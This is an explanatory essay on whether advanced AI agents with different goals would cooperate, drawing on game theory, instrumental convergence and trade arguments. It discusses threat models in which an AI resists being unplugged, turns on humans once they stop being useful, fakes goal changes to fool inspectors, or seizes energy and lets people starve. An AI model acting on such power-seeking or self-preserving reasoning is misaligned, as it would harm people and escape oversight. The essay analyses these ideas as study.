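# Would advanced agents cooperate with agents that have different goals?

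## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Economists, biologists and political philosophers have long studied why parties with different aims cooperate. People who disagree about nearly everything still trade, keep contracts and mostly leave each other alone. Since the late 2000s, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether AI systems with their own goals would do the same, in particular a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task. They worry about misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from those their makers, or humanity, would want. A mistake in a system's goals matters less if the system would find it worthwhile to deal fairly with parties that want other things, but it may matter a great deal if the system would deal fairly only with its equals.

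An *agent* is anything that chooses actions to achieve its goals, such as a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system similarly and said he did not care whether it ran on neural nets or theorem provers. On his website, Self-Aware Systems, he applied the same reasoning to committees, insect hives and bacteria. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. In this literature, an agent can "want" something without feeling anything. *Instrumental value* is the value something has only as a means to final goals, as money does for most people.

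### When different goals leave room for a deal

Suppose one agent has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, another has the final goal of making as many stamps as possible, and neither cares about the other's product. Both run on the same fixed supply of ten units of electricity, and each can hold back or grab. In each cell below, the first number is the paperclip agent's payoff and the second is the stamp agent's.

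| | Stamp agent holds back | Stamp agent grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip agent holds back** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Paperclip agent grabs** | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to ten, so whatever one agent gains the other loses, and no agreement could benefit both. The conflict comes entirely from the shared need for electricity. Two paperclip agents that each counted only their own clips would face the same table.

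Suppose the paperclip agent owns a warehouse of paper and the stamp agent owns a warehouse of wire. The paperclip agent values the paper at 1, since it can be used to wrap clips, and the wire at 3. The stamp agent values the wire at 1 and the paper at 3. They can swap only if both agree.

| | Stamp agent agrees | Stamp agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip agent agrees** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Paperclip agent refuses** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

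The deal is possible here because the agents' goals differ. If both agents wanted clips, both would want the wire, and this swap would help only one of them. Omohundro (2009), in *Coopetition in Biology, Economics, and AI*, calls this "complementary wants" and gives the example of a cleaner fish that wants food and a hammerhead that wants clean skin. In most real dealings, the parties' interests partly overlap and partly conflict, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* classes these as "mixed-motive". Even a gazelle and its predator fit this description. They compete for the gazelle's meat, but Omohundro notes that both do better by avoiding a useless chase.

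Without the counter, the swap is harder. Each agent must decide whether to ship its warehouse's contents before it learns whether the other has shipped. An agent that ends up with both materials gets 5, because the two are worth slightly more together than apart, and an agent left with neither gets 0.

| | Stamp agent ships | Stamp agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip agent ships** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
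| **Paperclip agent keeps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. The paperclip agent does better by keeping, whether the stamp agent ships (5 against 3) or keeps (1 against 0). The stamp agent can reason the same way, so both keep and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had shipped. *Cooperation* means giving up or risking something so that the other agent also does better, either in exchange for a benefit or out of concern for the other agent. Here, shipping is cooperating, and keeping is what game theorists call *defecting*.

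The prisoner's dilemma can arise between unselfish agents, though people often describe it as a problem of selfishness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, agents who rationally pursue any goals at all may all have less success than if they had not each pursued them individually. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) describes a game between humans and a paperclip-making agent that feels neither pleasure nor pain. Humans who care about human lives and nothing about paperclips would think it right to defect even against a cooperating partner, and the paperclip agent is in the mirror-image position. Both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a postscript, reprinted with the essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky denies that rational agents must always defect in a single round, since a partner might cooperate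 if it expects you to do the same. The prospect of meeting again can also change which choice is rational.

### What counts as doing better

Whether a deal is a gain depends on what it is compared with. One possible comparison is the *no-interaction baseline*, which is how well a party would do if the other did not exist. Another is the *disagreement point*, which is how well it would do if bargaining failed. In the warehouse example the two are the same, because an agent without a deal keeps its own stock and gets 1, as it would alone. They differ once one side can harm the other.

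Say each agent, left alone in the world, would have 6 units of energy. The stamp agent is the stronger, and if talks fail it attacks. It ends up with 7 units, the paperclip agent is left with 2, and the fight burns the remaining 3. A deal saves those 3 units. Suppose the agents split the saving evenly:

| | Paperclip agent | Stamp agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-interaction baseline | 6 | 6 | 12 |
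| Disagreement point | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Deal | 3.5 | 8.5 | 12 |

Each agent gains 1.5 units relative to the disagreement point, but the paperclip agent ends up 2.5 units below its no-interaction baseline. So when a weaker party rationally accepts a bargain, we can infer very little about whether it is better off for having met the stronger one.

The stamp agent can also gain by making a fight worse for the paperclip agent. If it arms itself until a fight would leave the paperclip agent with nothing and itself still with 7 units, peace saves 5 units. Splitting those 5 evenly gives the paperclip agent 2.5 and the stamp agent 9.5. *Leverage* is the power to withhold something the other party needs, or to impose a loss on it. The paperclip agent has a little leverage here, because fighting it burns energy the stamp agent wants.

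### Why one agent might value another's success

Suppose the paperclip agent helps to produce stamps. It could be doing so because the stamp agent supplies it with wire. The stamp agent's success is then useful to it, much as a healthy cleaner fish is useful to the hammerhead, but only while the supply lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the standard warning about relying on such cooperation in *The Superintelligent Will*. He imagines an agent whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi. It may behave well towards humans while that helps the calculation, but it turns on them as soon as it expects to calculate more decimals by destroying them.

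A different reason is that the agent has changed its own goals because it benefits from the change. Bostrom describes an agent that misses good deals because nobody trusts it to fulfil its side. If others can inspect its goals, it can adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them check. It can then make a *commitment*, which is a promise that it will still find best to keep when the time comes, or that it cannot break. Omohundro's talk gives a more hostile example, credited to Carl Shulman, in which a system adds a desire for retribution to its goals, even at a loss to itself, and reveals the change to deter attackers. The agent adopts such a goal for instrumental reasons, but the goal itself is final, and an agent normally has reason to protect its final goals from change. The goal could therefore outlast the bargain that prompted it, provided the agent really adopted it and did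 not just fool the inspectors.

Lastly, an agent may care how well the other does, which Omohundro's slides call compassion. The line between caring and having adopted a goal is not always sharp. Bostrom mentions people who don't particularly like children but decide to have one, correctly predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake.

As long as cooperation benefits these agents, an observer could easily mistake one kind for another. A long record of good conduct does not show which kind an agent is, and the difference matters most when the agent's partner stops being useful to it.

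### What intelligence does and does not settle

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so an intelligent agent need not be compassionate. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows some exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. He also leaves open whether a fully *rational* agent would have to recognise moral facts and act on them. His thesis requires only that an agent could plan superbly without doing so. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely people are to build them, although Bostrom thinks it is probably easier to build a machine that values only digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

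The companion idea, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His usual example is a chess robot, which has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't win games unplugged, and a reason to acquire more computing power, because that would help it play better. Bostrom argues more generally that many intelligent agents will probably pursue whatever raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists survival, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

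An *insatiable goal*, such as making as many paperclips as possible, is one that an agent can always advance further with more resources. Bostrom points out that even a modest goal can have this property. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using matter and energy to check that it has 32, if it had no better use for them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents don't necessarily pursue whatever would be useful for their goals. Money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that convergence arguments tend to assume a single overriding goal, whereas evolved agents such as humans have several values that conflict and shift with context. These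 are good objections to the claim that advanced AI *will* grab everything within reach. They are weaker against the conditional claim that an agent would have reason to do so if nothing among its goals weighed against it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests that reasoning more formally. He assumes that we know nothing about an agent's final goals, and models this by assigning utilities to outcomes at random, favouring none in advance. Roughly, a goal is convergent if a rational agent with such random utilities is more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in treating power as a convergent goal, but that in many situations we cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction that agents will pursue power is firmer for those with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power,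 which are also the agents that others would be least able to restrain.

Convergent goals give agents reasons both to cooperate and to compete, so convergence alone does not settle the dispute over cooperation. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) report Mark Waser's argument that cooperation, collaboration and trade are themselves convergent goals, because partners who can do things an agent cannot will usually help it get whatever it wants. But the paperclip agent and the stamp agent both need energy and matter, and only a limited amount is within reach. Omohundro includes both possibilities in his later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), where he writes that systems will want to take what others have "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder."

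Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect agents to trade only while trade gains them more than force. If *t* is what an agent gains from trade, *f* is what it gains from seizure, and *c* is the losses and risks of seizing, then trade is better when *t* > *f* − *c*. An optimist about cooperation will stress that a living partner keeps producing, which raises *t*, and that fighting is ruinous, which raises *c*. A pessimist will reply that *c* falls as one side grows stronger than the other, and that *t* also falls once the stronger side can make whatever the weaker one sells.

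Their formal model divides the universe into regions and assigns the agent a utility for the state of each one. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it loses nothing by harvesting resources there, as long as the harvest yields at least as much as it uses and diverts nothing the agent needs elsewhere, so its indifference does not protect the region's inhabitants. But the model has only one agent. Everyone else is part of the environment and responds by fixed rules, so the theorems cannot capture a neighbour who bargains, retaliates or finds allies. Bostrom concedes a similar limit to his own argument, which strategic considerations complicate in ways nobody yet fully understands when a superintelligence is unsure whether it has powerful rivals.

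### Cooperation among the strong, and inclusion of the weak

People who disagree about whether advanced agents would cooperate are often answering different questions. One is whether the agents that come to dominate the future will cooperate with each other. Another is whether they will extend that cooperation to weaker agents, including humans. Peter McCluskey's essay *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* separates the two and finds far better support for cooperation among dominant agents than for the inclusion of humans.

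Agents can cooperate without benefiting anyone outside the group. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of AI agents built on language models, defines cooperation as action or communication aimed at mutual benefit between two or more agents. Its examples include gifts of resources and proposals for joint attacks. By this definition, two agents that plan a raid together are cooperating, even though the raid would harm others.

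In 2009, Omohundro asked whether two entities of unequal power could coexist. His abstract for the talk, *Co-opetition in Economics, Biology, and AI* (2009), gives a guarded yes for "some range" of weaker entities. Posing a hard problem appears to take fewer resources than solving one, so a weaker party could make itself too complicated for a stronger one to sense and predict with a reasonable amount of effort. This leverage protects the weaker party only while it can still make itself that hard to predict. A party too weak to do so, with little to offer in trade, would have to rely on promises it had secured while it was stronger, or on somebody caring about it for its own sake.

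## The case from repeated dealings

In the prisoner's dilemma, the paperclip agent and the stamp agent had to choose only once, but most dealings are part of a series. A supplier that cheats a customer loses that customer's future orders. If those orders are worth enough, a supplier that cares only about money will still deliver, even without goodwill, shared goals or a court to enforce the deal.

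The best-known statement of this case is *The Evolution of Cooperation*, in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) asked when cooperation would emerge among self-interested players with no authority above them. He assumed little about the players. Their payoffs don't have to be comparable, so one agent's can be measured in paperclips and the other's in stamps. The players don't have to be rational or even conscious, and Axelrod applied the same framework to nations and bacteria.

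Agents don't have to like each other to cooperate. In the trenches of the First World War, small units on opposite sides often faced each other for long periods, and many avoided doing serious harm between the big battles as long as the other side did the same. One British officer recalled taking over a sector from French troops who never fired first but answered each shot with two. The generals on both sides wanted constant attrition but had trouble enforcing it.

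### When it pays to keep cooperating

Suppose the two agents play the warehouse game repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before: 3 each if both ship, 1 each if both keep, and if only one ships, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. The *discount factor*, *w*, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. It is below 1 because agents may be impatient and there may not be a next round. A payoff of 1 in every round, starting now, is worth 1 + *w* + *w*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *w*).

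Say the stamp agent ships until the paperclip agent keeps its goods once, and never ships again after that. Game theorists call this permanent retaliation. If the paperclip agent always ships, it gets 3/(1 − *w*). If it keeps its goods from now on, it gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Shipping is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, which means *w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

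An agent that cheats gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so it has no reason to cheat if it values each round at least half as much as the one before.

*Tit for tat* is more lenient than permanent retaliation. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. Always defecting earns the same against either strategy, so deterring it again requires a discount factor *w* of at least 0.5. But because tit for tat resumes cooperating as soon as its partner does, the partner can also alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That sequence is worth 5/(1 − *w*²), and steady cooperation is worth at least as much only when 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5, or *w* ≥ 2/3. The table compares the three ways of playing against tit for tat.

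| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

Axelrod showed that if any strategy can exploit tit for tat, then either always defecting or alternating between defection and cooperation can. This is because tit for tat remembers only one move, so the best way to exploit it can always be reduced to repeating a sequence of at most two moves. The resulting threshold, a discount factor of 2/3, isn't demanding. If agents discount the future only because the game might end, it means they expect to meet three times on average.

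### Axelrod's tournaments

The calculation shows that tit for tat can persist once everybody uses it. Axelrod also wanted to know how it would do against a mixture of strategies, so he invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament. Using the payoffs above, each of the fourteen entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random.

The winner was tit for tat, the simplest program in the field, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto. It averaged 504 points a game. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 each, and two that always defected would get 200. The top eight entries, and no others, were "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that never defect first, except perhaps in the last couple of moves. The lowest-scoring nice program averaged 472 points, and the highest-scoring of the others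 averaged 401.

The greedier programs mostly lowered their own scores. An entry called Joss played tit for tat, except that it defected a tenth of the time after its partner had cooperated. In its game against tit for tat, Joss first defected unprovoked on the sixth move. Tit for tat retaliated, and the two then took turns defecting. After Joss made a second unprovoked defection on move 25, both programs defected for the rest of the game. Joss finished ahead by 241 to 236, but both scores were low.

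Axelrod published his analysis and invited entries for a second tournament. He got 62, from six countries, and the entrants had all seen the results of the first. Each move had a 0.346% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan for the ending. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again and won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen.

Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to four traits. It is nice, meaning that it is never the first to defect. It retaliates at once, so the other player doesn't benefit from defecting. It forgives after retaliating once, so the two can return to cooperating. And it is clear enough for the other player to recognize its strategy and adapt. Even a generous program could do badly if it lacked one of these traits. Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first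 tournament if it had been entered. It came 24th in the second, where a program called Tester exploited it by defecting every other move.

Tester itself only came 46th, and a simulation of Axelrod's suggests that exploiters eventually run out of programs to exploit. He simulated a series of further tournaments, or generations, in which each program became more common in proportion to its score. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that wasn't nice, grew for about two hundred generations by exploiting weaker programs. As those programs disappeared its score fell, and by the thousandth generation it had died out too, while tit for tat was still growing.

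Tit for tat's win was partly luck. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code of the second tournament and ran it 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs and a more elaborate relative of it, by Otto Borufsen, won about 31%, so a different program could easily have won the original tournament. The field also suited tit for tat. Programs cooperated 75% of the time on average, partly because many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with tit for tat or to resemble it.

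Knight and colleagues then put the original programs into a tournament of 272 strategies. The best of the originals, Borufsen's program, came sixteenth, and tit for tat ranked below it. Researchers had trained eleven of the top sixteen by computer instead of designing them by hand. The top strategies cooperated strongly with each other but not with lower-ranked ones, and they appear to have succeeded partly by exploiting the lower-ranked ones. Those strategies did worse because they chose badly, not because they had less power, so this isn't direct evidence about how powerful agents would treat powerless ones. It is evidence against the idea that a strategy has to treat everybody well to succeed.

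### What the folk theorem leaves open

Game theorists have a much more general result than the one for tit for tat, called the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. It covers any average payoffs that the players could reach by some pattern of play, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself if the others did their worst. If the players are patient enough and the game has no fixed end, some set of strategies produces those payoffs and gives no player a reason to change its own strategy alone.

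The theorem allows for cooperation, but it covers a great many other outcomes as well, so it doesn't show that cooperation will happen. People usually cite it as good news. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, for example, summarises it as the result that repeated interaction can establish cooperation through reciprocal strategies.

For example, suppose the paperclip agent ships in every round, the stamp agent ships only in every second round, and any departure from this pattern sets off permanent retaliation. The stamp agent averages 4 points a round and the paperclip agent 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the paperclip agent still does better by keeping to the arrangement than by breaking it, because retaliation leaves both with 1 point a round. The stamp agent has no reason to break it either. Equal sharing is also stable, and the theorem doesn't determine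 which of the two arrangements the agents will end up with.

Permanent mutual defection is also stable, at any discount factor, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. Axelrod found that cooperation can still start from a small cluster of tit-for-tat players, provided that such a cluster exists and its members meet. At a discount factor of 0.9, a tit-for-tat player gets 30 points from meeting another tit-for-tat player and 9 from meeting a player that always defects, while defectors get 10 from each other. If about 5% of the tit-for-tat players' dealings are with each other, they do better than the defectors around them.

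The theorem's lower limit also depends on how much damage the players can do to each other. In the warehouse game, neither agent can push the other below 1, because each can refuse to ship. In the earlier energy example, the stronger agent could arm itself until a fight would leave the weaker one with nothing. Almost any division would then satisfy the theorem, including ones that leave the weaker agent far below its no-interaction baseline.

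### Reputation

An agent that will never meet its partner again may still have a reason to behave well if others hear how it behaved. For example, a shop that cheats a tourist can lose future customers who hear about it. Biologists call this kind of cooperation *indirect reciprocity*, as opposed to the *direct reciprocity* of two parties who keep dealing with each other.

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives simple conditions for cooperation through direct and indirect reciprocity, as well as among relatives, among neighbours in a network and through competition between groups. In its model, one agent gives up *c* to provide another with a larger benefit *b*. Direct reciprocity requires the chance *w* that the same two agents meet again to exceed *c*/*b*. Two reciprocators who help each other in every round then earn (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) each, which is more than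 the *b* a cheat gets from a reciprocator who helps once and then stops.

Indirect reciprocity depends on *q*, the chance that an agent knows its partner's reputation. Suppose agents help everyone except those they know to be cheats. A cheat gets *b* only when its partner doesn't know its reputation, so it averages (1 − *q*)*b*, while an honest agent gets *b* − *c*. The honest agent does better when *q* > *c*/*b*. If the helper loses 1 and the other side gains 4, honest agents do better as long as agents know their partners' reputations more than a quarter of the time.

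Reputation strengthens the case considerably because it covers one-off dealings. But its effect depends on what an agent is known for. Axelrod thought the American government escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965 mainly to keep a reputation that would deter other challengers. An agent could also become known for dealing fairly with parties that can hit back and ruthlessly with parties that can't. That reputation would hurt the agent only if future partners objected to the ruthlessness itself or took it as a sign of how they would be treated if they became weak. Otherwise, the agent's concern for its reputation wouldn't protect weak parties.

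### Mistakes

Tit for tat is known to handle accidents badly. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another accident, which is as likely to leave both defecting as to restore cooperation. Over a long enough game, however rare the accidents are, they spend equal time in all four possible outcomes and average 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance of an action being flipped, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten.

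The usual reply is to forgive more, as *generous tit for tat* does by sometimes cooperating even after its partner has defected. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) reviews work that found it more stable than strict tit for tat when players make mistakes, because forgiveness ends the retaliation that a mistake sets off. But too much forgiveness makes defection worthwhile. At the usual payoffs, a single defection gains 2 points, and being punished for it loses 3. A patient partner is therefore deterred only if the chance of punishment is at least 2/3, so generous tit for tat can forgive at most one defection in three.

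Another strategy, *win-stay, lose-shift*, repeats its last move if that scored well and switches otherwise. After an accidental defection, two such players both defect for one round, score badly, and return to cooperation. But a player that accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator gets 5 points, so it keeps defecting. A strategy that restores cooperation after accidents can therefore still exploit players who never retaliate.

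Accidents are harder to handle in large groups. A player who withholds cooperation to punish one offender also punishes everybody else, and has little control over what any of them does next.

### A last round that everyone can see coming

If both players know that round 200 is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, because there is no later round in which to punish or reward. But then nothing they do in round 199 can affect round 200, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 199 either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this *backward induction*, and it implies that the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

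In practice, players rarely know when their last meeting will be, and *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that cooperation becomes feasible when they don't. Even in Axelrod's first tournament, where entrants knew the length of the games, the successful programs cooperated until almost the end.

An uncertain ending sustains cooperation only while it seems far enough away. Axelrod quotes Caesar's explanation that Pompey's allies deserted him because they thought his prospects were hopeless. He also cites manufacturers on the edge of bankruptcy, whose best customers start refusing to pay and claim that the goods are defective. These customers cooperated because they expected to need the manufacturer again, and they can stop once that expectation is gone without any change in their characters. A party whose power is visibly declining can expect the same from partners who were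 only reciprocating.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that some simple strategies can force an opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma to accept an unfair share. Most researchers had assumed this was impossible for about thirty years after Axelrod's tournaments. These strategies belong to a class called *zero-determinant* strategies, which let one player fix a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does.

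An extortioner uses this to claim a multiple of its partner's gains. With a factor of 3, it always gains three times as much as its partner, measured from the mutual-defection payoff of 1. One such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only its partner defected, 7/26 after only it defected, and 0 after both defected. The partner can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's even more. Its best reply is to cooperate every time, which gives the extortioner about 3.73 points a round and the partner 1.91. The partner does better than under mutual defection but much worse than it would with a fair partner.

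In Press and Dyson's simulations, a partner that adjusted its play step by step to improve its own score always ended up giving in completely. A partner that understood what the extortioner was doing could also refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' scores in the hope of better terms. This turns the game into an *ultimatum game*, in which one side proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. But if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and no longer responds to what its partner does, refusing achieves nothing, however intelligent the partner is.

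Later work made extortion look less threatening, at least in populations. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reports that extortionate strategies are evolutionarily unstable. One reason is that when two extortioners meet, each tries to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything beyond the 1 point for mutual defection. Two reciprocators would get 3 points each. Knight and colleagues also added a set of zero-determinant strategies and their rivals to Axelrod's field. The zero-determinant strategies were spread through the ranking, and a generous one came first.

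But an extortioner that rarely meets another extortioner doesn't have this problem. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) describes experiments that paired people with computer players. When the games were long enough and the people knew that they faced a computer, the extortionate strategy scored higher than the generous one. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. The evolutionary results are reassuring about a world of many similar agents that keep meeting copies of each other, but they are much less informative about one dominant agent facing many others.

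### What happens when one player can remove the other

Repeated dealings support cooperation only if the parties expect to meet again, can recognise each other when they do, and can each hurt the other or withhold something it wants. Intelligence doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. A more intelligent agent may be better at seeing that cooperation is in its interest when they hold, but it may also be better at noticing when they no longer hold, or at cheating and coming back under another name.

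Axelrod also explicitly assumed that no player can eliminate the other or leave the interaction. Retaliation deters only if the victim is still around to retaliate. The soldiers in the trenches had good reason for restraint because neither side could eliminate the other.

Suppose the stamp agent can take the paperclip agent's shipment in this round, for 5 points, and then destroy it and seize its warehouse. Let *v* be what the stamp agent gets in each later round and *k* the one-off cost of the attack, including the risk that it fails. Attacking is worth

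5 − *k* + *wv*/(1 − *w*),

while cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − *w*). The table leaves out *k*.

| Stamp agent's choice | Value when *w* = 0.5 | Value when *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate for ever | 6 | 30 |
| Attack; the warehouse produces nothing afterwards (*v* = 1) | 6 | 14 |
| Attack; running the warehouse costs 2 a round (*v* = 3) | 8 | 32 |
| Attack; running the warehouse costs 1 a round (*v* = 4) | 9 | 41 |

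If the warehouse is useless without its owner, removing the owner is no better for the stamp agent than provoking permanent retaliation, so a patient stamp agent will leave the owner alone. If the stamp agent can get 3 points a round by itself, only the cost of the attack deters it, and that cost has to be at least 2 points whatever the discount factor. If it can get 4 points a round, a more patient stamp agent is harder to deter. The attack has to cost at least 3 points if the discount factor is 0.5, but at least 11 if it is 0.9, because a more patient agent puts more weight on the later rounds in which it won't have to share.

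## The case from trade, property and law

The stamp agent could profit from destroying the paperclip agent only if it could run the captured warehouse well enough alone. Economists have long argued that a partner's work can be worth buying even when the buyer could do it better. Legal scholars add that property rights and courts can make honest dealing worthwhile between parties who don't trust each other. If both groups are right, agents with different goals and unequal abilities could coexist without sharing any values.

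### Trading with someone who is worse at everything

The economists' reason is David Ricardo's law of *comparative advantage*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, explains it with two imaginary countries, one of which works faster at everything.

| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| **Freedonia** | 6 hours | 4 hours |
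| **Sylvania** | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours, 18 on hotdogs and 8 on buns, and Sylvania works 50 hours, 30 on hotdogs and 20 on buns. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hotdogs in 9, for a total of 25 hours. Sylvania makes only hotdogs, and its 45 hotdogs take 45 hours. Both countries still get the food they want, but each works fewer hours.

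This works because the two countries give up different amounts of one good to make the other. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make a hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it takes. So both gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog, such as the example's price of 2. If Sylvania took exactly twice as long as Freedonia to make each good, neither country could gain by trading.

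The law doesn't determine how Freedonia and Sylvania share the gain. At a price of 1.6 buns per hotdog, the same purchase of 15 hotdogs would save Freedonia 2.6 hours and Sylvania only 1 hour.

### Trade compared with taking

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but objects to what people infer from it. The 26 and 50 hours are what the countries would work if they left each other alone, so comparing trade with those figures doesn't show whether Freedonia would gain even more by taking Sylvania's land. He points out that when Europeans reached the Americas, the labour of the people living there wasn't necessarily worth more to Europe than their land.

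Suppose Sylvania's pastures would cut Freedonia's time for 10 hotdogs from 6 hours to 5. Freedonia could then make all its own food in 23 hours. Trade saves it 1 hour and conquest saves it 3, so it has a selfish reason to invade if conquest takes less than 2 hours of its time for each batch of food this size. This is consistent with Ricardo's argument that both sides can gain from trade.

The law of comparative advantage also assumes that everyone's labour stays available, however little they are paid. There is some wage at which both sides gain from a day's work, but that wage may be too low to buy a day's food. Yudkowsky illustrates this with horses after the arrival of cars.

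Even if the weaker party has something the stronger one wants, the stronger one may not trade for it. Yudkowsky imagines trying to sell a biscuit to the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. Arnault might value the biscuit at more than $77, but he won't pay that if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, a superintelligence might have a use for human work but be able to get the same work from a machine using fewer resources.

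These objections refute the argument that comparative advantage by itself protects the weaker side from conquest. The stronger side could still do better by trading, depending on the resources conquest would take and how much the weaker side's continued work is worth.

### Limited computing power

The economist Noah Smith thinks human work could stay valuable for a long time because AI systems may be so good at certain tasks that doing anything else would waste their capacity. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) illustrate this argument with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees. An accountant would take a full hour but charge only $300, so she hires the accountant.

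An AI system can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of computer chips or energy than of time. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and that can maintain its own servers better than any person. If chips are scarce, every chip it uses to steer a maintenance robot is unavailable for finding primes. People don't need AI chips to live or work, so the system may prefer to hire them for maintenance and pay them in, say, vaccine formulas. Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily end this arrangement, because a more capable system gives up more by doing chores itself.

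The argument doesn't hold when the AI system is short of something that people also need. Salib and Goldstein's example is energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, before counting the energy lost in growing food. If a robot can do a person's daily work with 1 kilowatt-hour, a system short of energy won't give a person more than 1 kilowatt-hour for that work, which is less than the person needs to live. They conclude that such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and let people starve.

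They hope that a powerful AI system would solve its energy problem, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and then be limited by computing power again. But the opposite could happen just as easily, because a system with an insatiable goal and too few chips has a reason to build more chip factories, which need energy, materials and land. It could also run its maintenance robots on cheap chips that are no use for finding primes. Smith's argument therefore seems strongest while advanced chips are scarce and hard to make, and it is difficult to say how long that would last.

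### Sharing a law instead of values

People can also live on what they own, without selling labour. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that humans should care more about sharing a law with future robots than about sharing values. He compared the choice to picking a country to retire to, where cheap goods and protection from robbery matter much more than the inhabitants' values. If robots mainly get what they want through voluntary exchange, humans needn't worry much about what robots want. Once robots far outstrip humans, humans could live on their property, provided the law that keeps the peace among robots also keeps the peace between robots and humans.

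The argument depends mostly on that condition. Robots have a reason to protect humans if robbing humans would undermine every robot's property, but not if robots can easily treat human property as a special case.

Matthew Barnett has argued for giving AI systems a limited set of legal freedoms, such as owning property and selling their labour. He considers an AI system of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips. Stealing would risk imprisonment or deactivation, which would prevent it from getting any more paperclips, but if it can legally earn money, it can take a job and buy them. Barnett thinks even very powerful systems would usually do better to grow rich lawfully than to attempt a takeover, which could fail and would destroy wealth. He also expects AI systems to oppose robbing the weak, because each of them will one day be obsolete and weak itself.

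Barnett grants that an agent whose final goal is to steal or violate property rights would do so whatever freedoms it had. But he thinks such agents are a small minority, and that most agents would have no strong reason to harm humans under well-designed laws.

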